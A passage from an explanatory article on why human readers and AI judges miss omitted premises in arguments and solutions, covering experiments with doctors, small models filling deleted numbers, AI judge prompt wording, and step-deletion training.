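Omissions may not always be harder for people to catch than other errors. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught roughly a quarter to a third of the errors, whether omissions or false statements. The doctors may have had a good idea of what such a message should contain, while Park's online workers had no comparable idea of what a moral argument should contain.

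A second possibility is that readers fill the gap without noticing it. Madiraju had a small model, Gemma-4-E2B, continue partly written solutions. The model still reached the right answer 97.9% of the time when he deleted a number late in the solution, but only 34.5% of the time when he replaced the number with a wrong one. The model could therefore easily reconstruct most of the missing numbers, and a checker that does this automatically may not notice that anything was missing.

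Madiraju also found that models point out missing information more often when they can't continue without it. In one problem, Jones has 14 items to sell at an unstated price. Asked for the total in dollars "given that Jones was born in Ohio", the model replied that the problem contained no financial information. When the question instead began "given that Jones sells each of them for $3", it answered $42. Across four models, adding usable details like this lowered the rate of pointing out missing information by 8 to 30 percentage points. Madiraju acknowledges that accepting a price from the person asking is reasonable, so the experiment shows what prompts a model to check, not that models fail to check when told to.

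For human readers, Park and colleagues suggest a similar explanation. People often leave out premises that seem too obvious to state, and listeners supply them without asking whether they are true. The experiment did not test this, but a direct test would delete easily inferred steps from some arguments and hard-to-infer steps from others. If readers mainly fill gaps automatically, they should overlook more of the gaps where the missing step is easy to infer.

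The third explanation is that checkers see the gap but don't count it as an error. Park and colleagues provide some evidence for this by giving an AI judge three different prompts:

| Prompt | Omissions flagged | Clean chains flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether there is a factual or logical error | 31% | 20% | 0.35 |
| Defines omissions, contradictions and fabrications | 79% | 20% | 1.65 |
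| Also tells the judge to look for missing premises | 90% | 50% | 1.28 |

Defining the three kinds of error raised the detection rate by 48 points without adding false alarms. The judge must therefore have been able to recognise many omissions it had let pass. With the more insistent prompt, the judge caught a few more but mostly became readier to flag anything. The 79% may be somewhat inflated, because GPT-5.2 had already screened the material with the same three categories, and the researchers redid any chain in which it did not find the planted error. The human participants did not receive these definitions, so the experiment can't show how much the definitions would have helped them.

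These explanations can all be true at once. To catch an omission, a reader may need to know that omissions count as errors, have a way to search for them, and resist filling the gap too quickly.

### Has training helped?

None of these studies trained people on planted omissions and then tested them on new ones. Selden and Selden's interviews came closest, with undergraduates' verdicts improving as the interviewers asked them to reflect on the arguments. But there were only eight students, they were reconsidering the same arguments, and no comparison group reread the arguments without the questions. The assumption-naming exercise that Ghosh and colleagues tested had no clear benefit.

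The clearest improvements in models came from changing the instructions or dividing up the task, as Park and Fox did. Developers have also trained models to catch missing steps. *Mind the Gap* (2025) describes a method that takes complete mathematical solutions, deletes one to three steps from each, and trains a model to find the gaps and fill them in. Li and colleagues also included deleted steps when they trained their medical verifier, which did much worse on natural errors than on planted ones.

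Deleting steps from a sound solution produces only gaps that a true statement can fill. Natural gaps are sometimes harder to fill correctly. In the argument about √n, the only short way to connect the two statements is the false rule that anything that keeps increasing grows without limit. A model that has learned to repair every gap might add that rule and make the argument look more complete.

Practice material for raters and critics could include both kinds of gap. The learner would write down the rule that connects two steps, then decide whether the rule is true and whether its conditions hold. Writing the rule down would turn a search for something missing into a check of something on the page, much as Fox's list of facts did for medical notes. The learner would also practice what the mathematicians seemed to be doing when they looked back and forth between the lines.
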